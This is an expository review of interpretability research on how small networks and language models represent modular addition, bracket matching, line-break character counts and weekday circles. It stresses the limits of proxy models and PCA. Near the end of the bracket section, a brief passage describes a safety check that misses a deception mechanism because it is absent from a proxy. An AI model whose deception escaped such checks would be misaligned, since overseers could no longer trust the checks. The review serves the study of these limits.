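Zhong and colleagues examined the weights of one related network and found 44 hidden units that did the doubling for a single circle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that they checked the doubling by computing the output for every input, and aims to explain how the units do it.

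The method fails for inputs on opposite sides of the circle. On the 12-hour clock, the vectors for 1 and 7 add to zero, as do those for 2 and 8, so the sum does not determine whether the answer is 8 or 10. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exact opposites, but some sums are still very short. On Model A's circle with frequency 17, inputs 26 apart give a sum of length 0.05. The same inputs give lengths of 1.06 and 0.68 on its circles with frequencies 3 and 44, so using several circles solves most of the problem.

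To test this, Zhong and colleagues replaced Model A's embeddings with their first two principal components, leaving one circle. Accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero for certain differences between the inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts. Accuracy with three circles was 91.4%. Across all inputs and answers, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. This is strong evidence for the account of Model A, because the formula correctly described how an intervention changed the scores. In Model B, accuracy with one circle did not depend on the difference between the inputs.

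### Two diagnostics

Zhong and colleagues defined two measures to classify many networks automatically. The first, gradient symmetricity, uses the score *Q*_abc that the network gives answer *c* for inputs *a* and *b*. The gradient of this score with respect to the embedding *E*ₐ points in the direction in which moving *E*ₐ raises the score fastest. Gradient symmetricity is the cosine of the angle between the gradients for *E*ₐ and *E*_b, averaged over a sample of *a*, *b* and *c*.

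A network that uses only the sum *E*ₐ + *E*_b has a gradient symmetricity of 1, because moving either embedding has the same effect. For an exact Clock with one circle, the two gradients point at angles *w*(*c* − *b*) and *w*(*c* − *a*). The cosine of the angle between them is cos *w*(*a* − *b*), which averages 0 over all inputs.

The second measure, distance irrelevance, uses only the scores of correct answers:

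distance irrelevance = (average over *d* of the standard deviation among pairs with *a* − *b* = *d*) / (standard deviation among all pairs).

A value near 0 means that the difference between the inputs accounts for nearly all the variation, as the Pizza formula implies, while a value near 1 means that the difference accounts for very little.

| Network | Attention | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance | Classified as |
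|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Constant | 99.37% | 0.17 | Pizza |
| Model B | Ordinary | 33.36% | 0.85 | Clock |

The values for Model A fit the Pizza well. Model B's are harder to interpret, because its gradient symmetricity of 33% is well above the 0 of an exact Clock. An exact Clock would also give every correct answer the same score, so its distance irrelevance would be 0/0, which is undefined. Model B's distance irrelevance of 0.85 therefore shows that the scores vary for reasons other than distance, but it is not direct evidence that the network adds angles.

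Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the attention depended on the inputs and found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock as that share grew. Wider networks needed a larger share to switch, and one with 1,024 units per embedding remained a Pizza even with ordinary attention. Many networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged their embeddings in clean circles, while others arranged them in lines or three-dimensional curves.

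### The re-analysis after the embedding layer

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (December 2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues rejected the division into two algorithms. They examined what the network does after attention has combined the two embeddings. For each unit in the first hidden layer, they recorded the value that enters the ReLU for all 3,481 pairs of inputs modulo 59. They then grouped the units by frequency and applied PCA to each group.

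An exact Clock would place all pairs with the same answer at a single point, giving 59 points on a circle, while a Pizza would spread the pairs over a disc. The researchers tested one Clock network and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and both gave the same disc. Its two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance.

They explain the disc by a simple formula that approximates most first-layer units:

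value entering the unit = cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + ψ).

The constants φ and ψ, called phases, determine which values of *a* and *b* activate the unit most. If the phases are equal, the formula becomes 2 cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ), which depends only on the vector sum *E*ₐ + *E*_b. A group of such units forms a disc. If the phases are unrelated, the group depends on all four coordinates of the two embeddings and forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

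A unit with equal phases is most active when *a* = *b*. To see how common this was, the researchers trained 703 new networks of each of four architectures, according to their appendix. In networks with constant or ordinary attention, the activity of most units peaked at or near *a* = *b*, and the distributions of the peaks were very similar for the two kinds of attention. In networks that placed the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them, the peaks were widely scattered and the units formed a torus.

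This is good evidence that networks with ordinary attention do not turn their embeddings directly into a clean circle of answers. Their first hidden layer receives mostly vector sums, as in the Pizza algorithm. The evidence that both architectures implement the same algorithm is weaker.

First, the appendix reports that some units in networks with ordinary attention also contain a term that depends on the angle sum, so attention does some of the multiplying. The variance figure cannot show that this term is unimportant, because even 1% of the variance can determine an answer, as in the earlier PCA example. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did not test whether the Clock network still worked when its first layer contained only the disc.

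Zhong and colleagues' diagnostics still distinguish between the architectures to some extent. The re-analysis computed gradient symmetricity for every combination of inputs and answer, then compared its distribution in the two kinds of network. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, the difference was 0.78, which the appendix labels "very strong", although the accompanying text calls it small. The difference for distance irrelevance was 0.21. Neither measure can classify every network correctly.

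Nanda and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Clock scores, which have no distance factor, explained 95% of the variation in their network's scores. If each circle had followed the Pizza formula exactly, Clock scores could have explained only 8/π² of the variation, or about 81%. The network's final scores were therefore evidently not those of a plain Pizza, although the re-analysis did not include this network.

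Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that all the networks are nevertheless variations on one method, because the disc is a flattened version of the torus. But the torus is the two circular embeddings taken together, so an exact Clock would start from it too. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), gives a more informative account of what the networks share. Each group of units narrows down the possible answers, and the groups together single out one. This description fits both Clock and Pizza networks because it leaves out how each group combines its inputs. Whether the two kinds of network use the same algorithm depends partly on how much of that detail counts as part of an algorithm.

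### What a shape in one layer can establish

A circle in the embeddings shows that the network has arranged the numbers in a way that suits modular addition. Removing other parts of the representation can show that the answers depend on the circle, as it did for Model A. Neither result shows how the network uses the circle, because adding angles and adding vectors both start from the same points. To tell the two methods apart, researchers had to examine later layers, change the embeddings, or measure how the scores varied with the inputs.

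Failing to find a simple shape is also inconclusive, because the shape may appear only in the right coordinates. Researchers had thought that networks trained on modular multiplication used a complicated mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes that conclusion to an analysis designed for addition. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 before repeating, so every number except 0 is a power of 3, and multiplying two such numbers amounts to adding their exponents. For example, 2 times 6 is 3² times 3³, which gives 3⁵, or 5. Analysing the network in terms of such exponents revealed a few clear frequencies, as in networks that add.

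The right structure can even be present in a network that gives the wrong answers. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied networks trained on modular addition with so many false labels that they did not generalize. The phases of their units still largely followed the pattern needed for correct addition. Idealized networks built from the extracted phases reached 95.8% accuracy, while the original networks reached 0.40%. Someone who looked only at the phases would have wrongly concluded that the original networks could add.

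## Bracket matching, where a reduced copy of the network fails on new inputs

For most tasks, unlike modular addition, researchers cannot test every input, so a simplified description may fit all the inputs they have tried and still be wrong about others. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman and colleagues (2023) looked for such failures in small transformers that match brackets. They compressed each network's internal representations and compared the compressed version's predictions with the original's. The two versions agreed on familiar kinds of sentence but often disagreed on new kinds.

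### The bracket task

A sentence in this task is a string of brackets of 20 types. It is balanced if every closing bracket has the same type as the most recent bracket still open. For example, ( { } ) is balanced, but ( { ) } is not. The depth at any point is the number of brackets still open.

Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 balanced sentences with brackets nested up to 10 deep. The network reads a sentence from left to right and predicts each next symbol. Its predictions of closing brackets are the informative ones, because only one of the 20 types can be right. After `{()[]`, for example, the only closing bracket allowed is `}`, and the network has to look past four nearer brackets to find the matching `{`.

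The structure of a sentence is its pattern of opening and closing brackets, whatever their types. The sentences ( { } ) and { ( ) } have the same structure. With 20 types of bracket, a structure with four pairs has 20⁴, or 160,000, possible combinations of types, so a sentence can be new even when its structure is familiar. The researchers made test sets of increasing difficulty. One contained new sentences with structures from the training data, another had structures the network had never seen, and another had sentences nested more than 10 deep.

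### Keys, queries and attention

A transformer finds the partner of a bracket with attention. At each position *i*, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers from the representation there: a query *q*ᵢ, a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ. The query at position *i* determines how strongly the layer weights each position *j* up to and including *i*:

*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ/√*d*),

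where *d* is the length of the keys. The weights add up to 1, and the layer passes on the average of the values, weighted by *a*ᵢⱼ. If the query at the end of { has a large product with the key of the opening {, most of the weight falls on that bracket, and its value can carry the type.

Two layers are enough for this task because the first can compute the depth at each position, and the second can then find the most recent opening bracket at the right depth. Earlier studies and this one found that the early layers of such transformers represent depth strongly.

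### Three ways to simplify the network

A proxy model is a copy of a network that runs with reduced versions of some of its representations. Friedman and colleagues made proxy models in three ways:

- They used SVD to find the main directions of the keys and queries, and kept only the parts of each key and query along the first few.
- They sorted the keys and queries into clusters, and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
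- They gave all the attention to the single position with the largest weight.

Each simplification makes the network easier to describe. Reducing the keys to a few dimensions lets one plot them and see which brackets a query will select. Restricting attention to a single position replaces a weighted average with a lookup.

The researchers measured how often the proxy and the original had the same top prediction. They also used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which detects changes even when the top prediction stays the same. This divergence is the square of the distance used in DeepView.

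As with Bonnasse-Gahot's swap test, equal accuracy would not guarantee equal predictions. An original network and a proxy that are each right on 90% of inputs may still disagree on as many as 20% of them. A proxy can also be more accurate than the original, and it is then unfaithful on the inputs that it gets right and the original gets wrong.

### Four dimensions were enough only for familiar structures

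With only four dimensions for its keys and queries, the proxy made nearly all the same predictions as the original network on sentences with familiar structures. A researcher who tested only such sentences would have had good reason to think that the network used nothing outside those four dimensions. The evidence would even have included an intervention, since removing the other dimensions from the running network changed almost nothing.

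The proxy's predictions often differed from the original network's on unseen structures, although the original still matched the brackets correctly. The original was therefore using information in the discarded dimensions that made little difference on familiar structures.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen in attention. Suppose two brackets have the keys (3, 0.5) and (3, −0.5), and a later position has the query (1, 4). The products are 5 and 1, so the first bracket gets about 94% of the weight. The first coordinate accounts for 97% of the keys' total squared length, so SVD keeps only that one. Without the second coordinate, both products are 3, and each bracket gets half the weight. As in the earlier problem, a small direction is decisive, but here the importance of a direction in the keys also depends on the queries. If sentences with familiar structures seldom require the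 network to choose between two such brackets, the error will not show up until the network is given sentences with new structures.

Clustering has a related weakness. If the centres come from familiar sentences, clustering must represent a bracket at depth 12 by the centre of a group of shallower brackets, regardless of how the original network would have handled it.

The proxy with single-position attention failed in the opposite direction, by being slightly more accurate than the original on sentences nested deeper than those in training. One possible reason is that ordinary attention always leaves a little weight on the wrong positions, and longer sentences have more of them. If the right bracket's score is 5 higher than every other, it gets 88% of the weight when there are 20 other positions but only 60% when there are 100. Single-position attention gives it 100% in both cases. Someone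 who studied this proxy would conclude that the network follows a clean matching rule and would expect it to handle deep nesting better than it does.

### From Java to other programming languages

Friedman and colleagues then trained a transformer on a less artificial task, completing Java code. They compared the transformer with its proxies on unseen Java code and on code in other languages. The proxies were again less faithful on the other languages than on Java.

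This result is harder to interpret than the bracket result. A network trained on Java is probably less certain what comes next in another language, and when two predictions have nearly equal probabilities, a tiny error in the proxy can change which one ranks first. Some of the extra disagreement may therefore be due to the original network's uncertainty rather than a feature missing from the proxy. The bracket test on unseen structures largely avoids this problem because the original still got those sentences right.

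The proxies showed no gap for one of the ways of dividing the training and test data in SCAN, a dataset in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions.

### Why important features can take up little variance

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, offer a likely explanation for the lost information. They trained a four-layer network to give two yes-or-no answers about a list of 32 ones and zeros. The easy answer was the value of one input. The hard answer was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which no single input reveals, since changing any of the four reverses the answer. The network gave both answers without error on held-out data, and it computed both from the penultimate layer with the same kind of linear rule.

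The two features nevertheless explained very different shares of the variance in that layer's activations. When the researchers predicted each activation from one feature's value alone, the easy feature explained more than 50% of the total variance and the hard one about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two neat clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, with no visible sign of the hard one.

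When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still gave the easy answer perfectly, but its hard answers were no better than chance until at least four components were kept. Removing the top components instead hurt the easy answers more. When the network had more easy features to learn, the hard feature moved into still later components, and eventually it was no longer visible in t-SNE plots either.

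The hard feature accounted for a small share of the variance but still had a substantial effect on the network's answers. The researchers took the average difference between representations with and without a feature, then added or subtracted multiples of it. They could reverse every answer about one feature without changing the answers about the other, and reversing the answers about the hard feature took a smaller change. If anything, the network was more sensitive to movement along the direction that PCA would drop.

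Part of the imbalance arises because networks usually learn easy features first, and features learned early tend to keep a larger share of the variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest seems to arise because a hard feature can be computed in several ways. For example, to decide whether exactly one of *X* and *Y* is true, a network can check for "*X* or *Y*, but not both" or for "*X* without *Y*, or *Y* without *X*". These methods leave different patterns in the activations, and one network may spread the feature's variance over several of them. After training the hard feature first and measuring the variance from every pattern in its four inputs, the researchers found no gap.

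Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the network learned both equally well. This is a problem for forecasting failures, because the rare cases are often the ones of interest.

The bias has exceptions. In one experiment, image networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, gave more variance to shape than to colour, although colour was easier to learn. Fully trained networks also gave slightly more variance to the hard feature when they were trained with the Adam optimizer and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. So one cannot assume that the small components contain the hard features.

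The experiment also does not prove what went wrong in the bracket networks. Lampinen and colleagues say only that their results hint at a cause. They also trained transformers to classify sentences with 20 types of brackets, nested up to 10 deep. Near the output, the type of the first bracket accounted for more variance than structural features did, which fits their explanation. But in the encoder, the part that reads the sentence, maximum depth accounted for the most. Showing that the same bias caused the SVD proxy to fail would require finding the feature that the proxy lost.

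### The case that larger models are different

Friedman and colleagues used small models and simplified one component at a time. Large language models might have more redundancy, or researchers might build better proxies for them. Current proxies are usually sparse autoencoders or transcoders. A sparse autoencoder has many more middle units than the layer it reproduces, but only a few are active for each input, which makes the units easier to label. A transcoder works similarly, but computes the output of a block of neurons from the block's input.

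Such proxies can match the original closely. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a proxy for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters had the same top prediction as the original on 98.7% of tokens, the words and parts of words the model processes. The paper used this figure to argue that poor proxies had not caused its findings. But the proxy with four-dimensional keys also agreed with its original almost everywhere on familiar sentences, so high agreement on one collection of prompts does not establish how a proxy behaves on others.

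A proxy sometimes matches the original network only because it was built to. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes one kind of proxy that adds error terms to make up for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce on a fixed prompt. This proxy matches the original exactly on that prompt, but the error terms have no interpretation and do not apply to other prompts.

Small errors can also grow as later layers process them. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders placed in later layers generally keep the network's output closer to the original. This could be because they reproduce those layers better or because their errors pass through fewer layers. The paper therefore proposes measuring each autoencoder's effect a fixed, small number of layers later, as well as at the final output.

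Like ordinary autoencoders, sparse ones minimise squared error, so they may share PCA's bias towards high-variance features, as Lampinen and colleagues warn. They may also be unstable. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) listed the 20 most active features in proxies for five families of language model, before and after rewording the input. They measured overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either, so two lists that share 10 features score 0.33. When they replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap averaged between 0.37 and 0.79, depending on the proxy. When they rephrased the whole input, it fell to between 0.13 and 0.54.

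A proxy whose features change when a sentence is reworded may still be faithful, because the original model may also process the reworded sentence differently. Ladner and Althoff found that their original model was sensitive to rewording, so they also calculated a guaranteed upper limit on the proxy's error over a whole region of similar inputs. For one layer of GPT-2, retraining the proxy to reduce this limit lowered it by about 90%. This is encouraging for building proxies that remain accurate under small changes, but a new structure or programming language is a much larger change than a synonym.

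### Predicting a network's rule from familiar inputs

Another reply is that the internals of the original network may still help predict its behaviour on new data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this with 270 small transformers that judged whether strings of round brackets were acceptable. In every training example, a counting rule (equal numbers of opening and closing brackets) and a nesting rule (properly matched brackets) gave the same answer. The networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. The researchers then gave them strings such as ) ( that pass the counting rule but fail the nesting rule.

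In some networks, certain attention heads, the separate attention units within each layer, distinguished the places where more brackets had closed than opened. The presence of such a head, identified from familiar data alone, predicted fairly well that a network would follow the nesting rule on the new strings.

The intervention test gave a more confusing result. Li and colleagues replaced all the attention in each network with equal attention to every earlier position. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 percentage points on average, while answers to the new strings changed substantially. The sizes of these two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Some of the heads that predicted the nesting rule worked against it, since networks with these heads followed the rule more often after their attention was made equal.

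If intervening on part of a network changes nothing on familiar inputs, that is only weak evidence that the part is unimportant. Judging it by those inputs alone is the same mistake that relying on the four-dimensional proxy can lead to. The study also shows that a feature can help predict a network's behavior without causing it. But the study relied on having many similar networks and knowing the two possible rules in advance. Researchers must first test many of the networks on the unfamiliar strings to learn which heads go with which rule. Developers of a large language model usually have one model and no such list of rules.

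### How to check a reduced copy

Analysts can test a proxy on new inputs just as they test a network, and Friedman and colleagues did this. The test inputs should differ from those used to fit the proxy in a way that matters for the task, such as structure or depth for brackets. Another random sample from the same source would not have revealed the failure. Causal claims need the same kind of test. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) warns that a variable found with the help of training may exist only on the narrow set of inputs used to find it.

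Researchers should compare the proxy's predictions with the original network's, including the network's mistakes, because accuracy alone would have made the single-position proxy look like an improvement. Reporting agreement separately for each kind of input also helps. If 95% of the test sentences are familiar, a proxy that matches the network on all of them can disagree with it on every unfamiliar one and still score 95%.

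When the proxy and the original disagree, the analyst can restore the discarded dimensions a few at a time and see which ones bring the original prediction back. Those dimensions are a clue to what the network uses. The analyst can also choose which dimensions to keep by their effect on the output instead of their variance, but this does not solve the problem if the analyst measures that effect only on familiar inputs, where the discarded dimensions may have none.

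In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) mainly advise describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible, over varied and deliberately altered conditions, before deciding that an account of its representations is complete. They doubt that a better distance measure or more interventions would be enough. Researchers usually use methods such as PCA to choose what to intervene on, so they may confirm that the prominent features matter and never test the others. A strong intervention can also mask the effect of a second mechanism that contributes to the same answer. Lampinen and colleagues do not reject the analysis of representations, since the prominent features in their networks did control part of the behaviour.

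A proxy is least reliable when used to show that a network lacks something. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of a safety check that finds no mechanism for deception in a proxy and passes the original model as safe. The original may compute the same outputs in a different way, so the mechanism could be missing only from the proxy. Comparing the two models on more kinds of input makes this less likely, but the comparison cannot reveal the missing mechanism if none of the inputs would make the original behave deceptively.

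## How a language model decides where to break a line

The bracket study ran reduced copies of small networks. Researchers can also leave a large model whole and look for the few dimensions it uses for one decision. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did this to study how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, such as old emails, source code and court rulings, where no line may exceed a set number of characters.

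### Counting characters the model never sees

A language model receives text as tokens, each represented by a single number. The number for "aluminum" doesn't indicate that the word has eight letters. But to break lines correctly, the model needs the number of characters already in the current line, the line width, and the length of the next word.

In the paper's main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide, and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called" so far. That is 42 characters, so eight are left. The next word should be "aluminum", which takes nine characters with the space before it, so the model has to start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which takes four and fits.

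The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku usually adapted to the width by the third line.

The model estimates the number of characters since the last line break mostly with attention heads in its first two layers. Each token's embedding carries information about the token's length. One head attends to the last line break for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the preceding four to eight tokens. Its output corresponds roughly to the number of tokens since the break multiplied by an average token length of four characters, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. Other heads do the same over different ranges. Five heads in the first layer together account for 93% of the variation in the true count, and eleven heads across both layers account for 97%.

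### Why the count lies on a curve

A linear probe on an early layer predicted the count very well, with an *R*² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), but Gurnee and colleagues found that the activations follow a curve rather than a single straight direction. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. The first six components captured 95% of the variance, and the points formed a twisting curve that resembles a helix in the first three. The curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but takes up six dimensions.

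The 95% refers only to differences between these averages. Averaging removes the effects of topic, grammar and everything else that varies between texts, so the six dimensions account for a much smaller share of the layer's total variance.

A simplified example shows how a curve helps the model. Transformers repeatedly rescale their activations to a similar overall size, so the example assumes that all 150 points must lie within a distance of 1 from the origin.

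| Arrangement | Dimensions | Distance between neighbouring counts |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced along a line | 1 | 0.013 |
| Evenly spaced around a circle | 2 | 0.042 |
| On three equal circles at once, with frequencies 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | 0.090 |

Neighbouring counts are nearly seven times as far apart in the third arrangement as on the line, so a little noise is less likely to make one count look like another. Giving every count its own dimension would put them 1.41 apart but would use 150 dimensions. Haiku's curve is a similar compromise, though unlike a circle it doesn't close. Sines and cosines fit it quite well, explaining at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components.

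Because of the compromise, straight-line distance in the six dimensions is a good guide only to small differences in the count. As the difference between two counts grows, the cosine similarity of their points falls below zero, then rises above it again, because the curve bends back. Even small differences are blurred, since probes trained to identify the exact count were typically off by five characters.

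### Finding the space left

The token for a line break stores the width of the line it ends, and these widths lie on a separate curve. An attention head finds the space left by comparing the current count with the width stored at an earlier line break. It compares them using the product of a query and a key, as in the bracket networks.

On a single circle, the count *i* and the width *k* would be at angles *wi* and *wk*, and the product of the two points would be cos *w*(*k* − *i*). If the head's weights first rotate the count forward by *s* places, the product becomes

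cos *w*(*k* − *i* − *s*),

which is highest when exactly *s* characters are left. With *s* = 8, it peaks at a count of 42 in 50-character lines and at 92 in 100-character lines, so one rotation works for every width. A straight line wouldn't allow this. The product of two positions on a line is proportional to *i* × *k*, which keeps growing as the line fills up and has no peak near the end.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the full curves, and called them boundary heads. Before the head's weights are applied, the directions for a count and a width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the direction for each count has a similarity close to 1 with the direction for a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such alignment.

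A single boundary head cannot measure the space left in a line. For example, one head's output was similar with 5 and with 17 characters left. Haiku uses several boundary heads, each with a different rotation, and their summed outputs trace a curve on which the possible values of the space left are evenly spaced. Two dimensions capture 92% of the variance along this curve. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted that there would be others, because a single head's output would not curve enough.

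### Comparing the space with the next word

About nine tenths of the way through the model, the space left on the line and the length of the next token vary along nearly perpendicular directions. The model adds the two together, so they can be pictured as a plane with the space left on the horizontal axis and the length of the next token on the vertical axis. A straight line across this plane separates words that fit from words that do not. For example, "tin", at (8, 4), fits, but "aluminum", at (8, 9), does not.

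The researchers derived this border from averaged activations in three dimensions, then applied it to individual places in real text. It separated places where the line should break from places where it should not with an AUC of 0.91. Some of the errors come from the three-dimensional simplification and some from Haiku's wrong guesses about the next word. The paper leaves open how the model handles words made of several tokens.

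For the "aluminum" prompt, the geometry gives a reason for the line break that is easy to understand. The next word needs nine characters, and the line has room for eight. Haiku seems to check only whether its most likely next word fits. Gurnee and colleagues compared its predictions with and without line breaks in the text and found no sign that it takes probability away from every word too long for the line and gives it to the line break.

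### Changing the count and misleading it

To test whether the model uses these dimensions, the researchers set the activations along the leading components of the count to zero in one early layer. The model's loss rose a great deal when the next token was a line break, and little otherwise. They then changed the count in the "aluminum" prompt without changing the text. If *a* is an activation and μ_c is the average activation for count *c*, the altered activation is

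*a*′ = *a* − μ₄₂ + μ_c.

They made this substitution in three neighbouring layers, both for the last word and for the word before it, which was given a correspondingly smaller count. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. A similar substitution in the two dimensions that represent the space left on the line also controlled the prediction.

This is strong evidence that the model uses the count in these dimensions, but it is less clear that the model uses nothing else. The substitutions cover a single prompt, and the first experiment shows that the model needs the dimensions, not that they are enough. In the bracket networks, the missing information mattered only on unfamiliar structures. A similar check here would keep only the six dimensions of the count and test the model on code or tables as well as prose.

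Another test used inputs built to mislead the count. The researchers found that the counting heads also respond to the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of changes to computer code, where it makes sense to start counting from a place other than the last line break. When they inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads put some of their weight on "@@" instead of the line break, and this disrupted the model's prediction of a new line.

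They then tried 180 pairs of characters. Without an inserted pair, the model gave the line break a probability of 0.79. Most pairs lowered it moderately and left the line break as the top prediction. A few, nearly all of them marks used in code, such as ">>" and "}}", lowered it a lot. The more a pair drew the heads' attention away, the more it tended to disrupt the prediction. "@@" misled the model in the same way when it had to say which of two lines was shorter, and it answered according to the length of the text after the mark.

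The account passed a demanding version of the prediction test, since it correctly predicted a failure on inputs nobody would normally write. But the result mainly confirms where the heads start counting, because a model that stored the count along a straight line would have failed too if the same heads measured it from the last line break. The best evidence for the curve is the alignment inside the boundary heads.

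### The same curve in open models

Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on Claude, because Anthropic doesn't publish its weights. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats the descriptive part on models whose weights are public, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters.

| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best probe *R*² | Layer | Variance in first three components |
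|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12.3% to 19.7%, depending on size | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% |

The better models again arranged the counts along a smooth, ordered curve. The signal was strongest in somewhat later layers than in Haiku, and three components held most of the variance, compared with six in Haiku. Pythia-410m did far better than the largest GPT-2, so size alone did not determine success. The researchers attribute the difference to how much formatted text each model was trained on.

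These results show that the curve isn't peculiar to Claude, but not that the open models use it, because T-Tech did not intervene on any of them. The smaller of the two Pythia models had the slightly better probe but predicted far fewer line breaks, so a probe's success was a poor guide to behaviour in these models. The lines also all had the same width. If every line has room for 150 characters, the space left is always 150 minus the count, so the same curve could represent either quantity. Anthropic's researchers could separate the two because their lines had many widths.

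### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) had already found curved representations that affect a language model's answers. Their paper, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, argues against the view that models represent every concept along a single direction. They call a group of dimensions irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be separable in this way, but the two coordinates of a point on a circle are not, because each limits the values the other can take.

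They searched for such groups by clustering sparse autoencoder features with similar directions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year lie in order around circles. They tested whether models use these circles by asking questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, so having the circles does not mean that a model can calculate with them.

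In Mistral and Llama, the researchers moved the point for the starting day or month to another place on the circle and set the rest of that token's activation to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle. This is good evidence that these models get the starting day from its place on the circle.

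It reveals less about how they do the addition. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds months with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary sums. To work out six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving the right distance around the circle, as in the Clock method for modular addition.

They showed this by copying part of the model's activation from one question into another. When they copied it from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. When they copied it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. The model does the addition around layer 18, but at the position where it gives its answer, a circle of months or weekdays appears only in layers 22 to 25.

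This account also explains some of the model's mistakes. When the model got a month question wrong, copying the activation into a sum gave the correct total 63% of the time. Asked which month is twenty months after October, for instance, the model could reach 30 but fail to convert it to June. Someone who knew only about the circle of months would probably have looked for the error in the wrong place.

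### Whether the space between the days means anything

If the days lie on a circle, one can measure the distance between two of them in a straight line or along the curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared both distances with how much the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B differed. They fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for each answer in layer 28 of 32, and another through the average output probabilities. They measured the difference between two sets of probabilities *p* and *q* by the Hellinger distance, ‖√*p* − √*q*‖/√2, and added it up along the curve of outputs. The table gives the correlation of each activation distance with this output distance.

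| Task | Distance along the curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The choice of distance matters. Moving an activation along the curve from one day to another made the most likely answer pass through the days in between, while moving it in a straight line made the answer jump between days that aren't neighbours. But layer 28 is close to the output, so its activations may be arranged by the answers the model is about to give. The correlations would then be partly circular, as with DeepView's distances.

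Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the experiment on the same model but moved the activation in layer 2. The output no longer changed smoothly. A small movement had little effect near each day but a large effect halfway between two days. The days of the week behaved like seven separate states arranged in a circle.

Engels and colleagues had suggested that the gaps represent the time of day, because "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found the same shift, but it was at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. They then had the model predict the hour a train leaves. Moving the weekday halfway to the next or previous day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, while a movement of the same length in a direction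 outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

This makes a distance along the weekday circle hard to interpret, because equal distances can have very different effects. The character count may be less affected, since it has 150 closely spaced values that blur into one another and the week has only seven. Measuring the model's sensitivity along the count curve would show whether it is.

### Knowing what to look for

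The researchers may have found the curve because they already knew which quantity to look for. They sorted the activations by character count before applying PCA, which tends to turn any slowly changing sequence into waves. A twisting curve could therefore appear even if the model never used the count, so the interventions matter more than the plots as evidence that it does.

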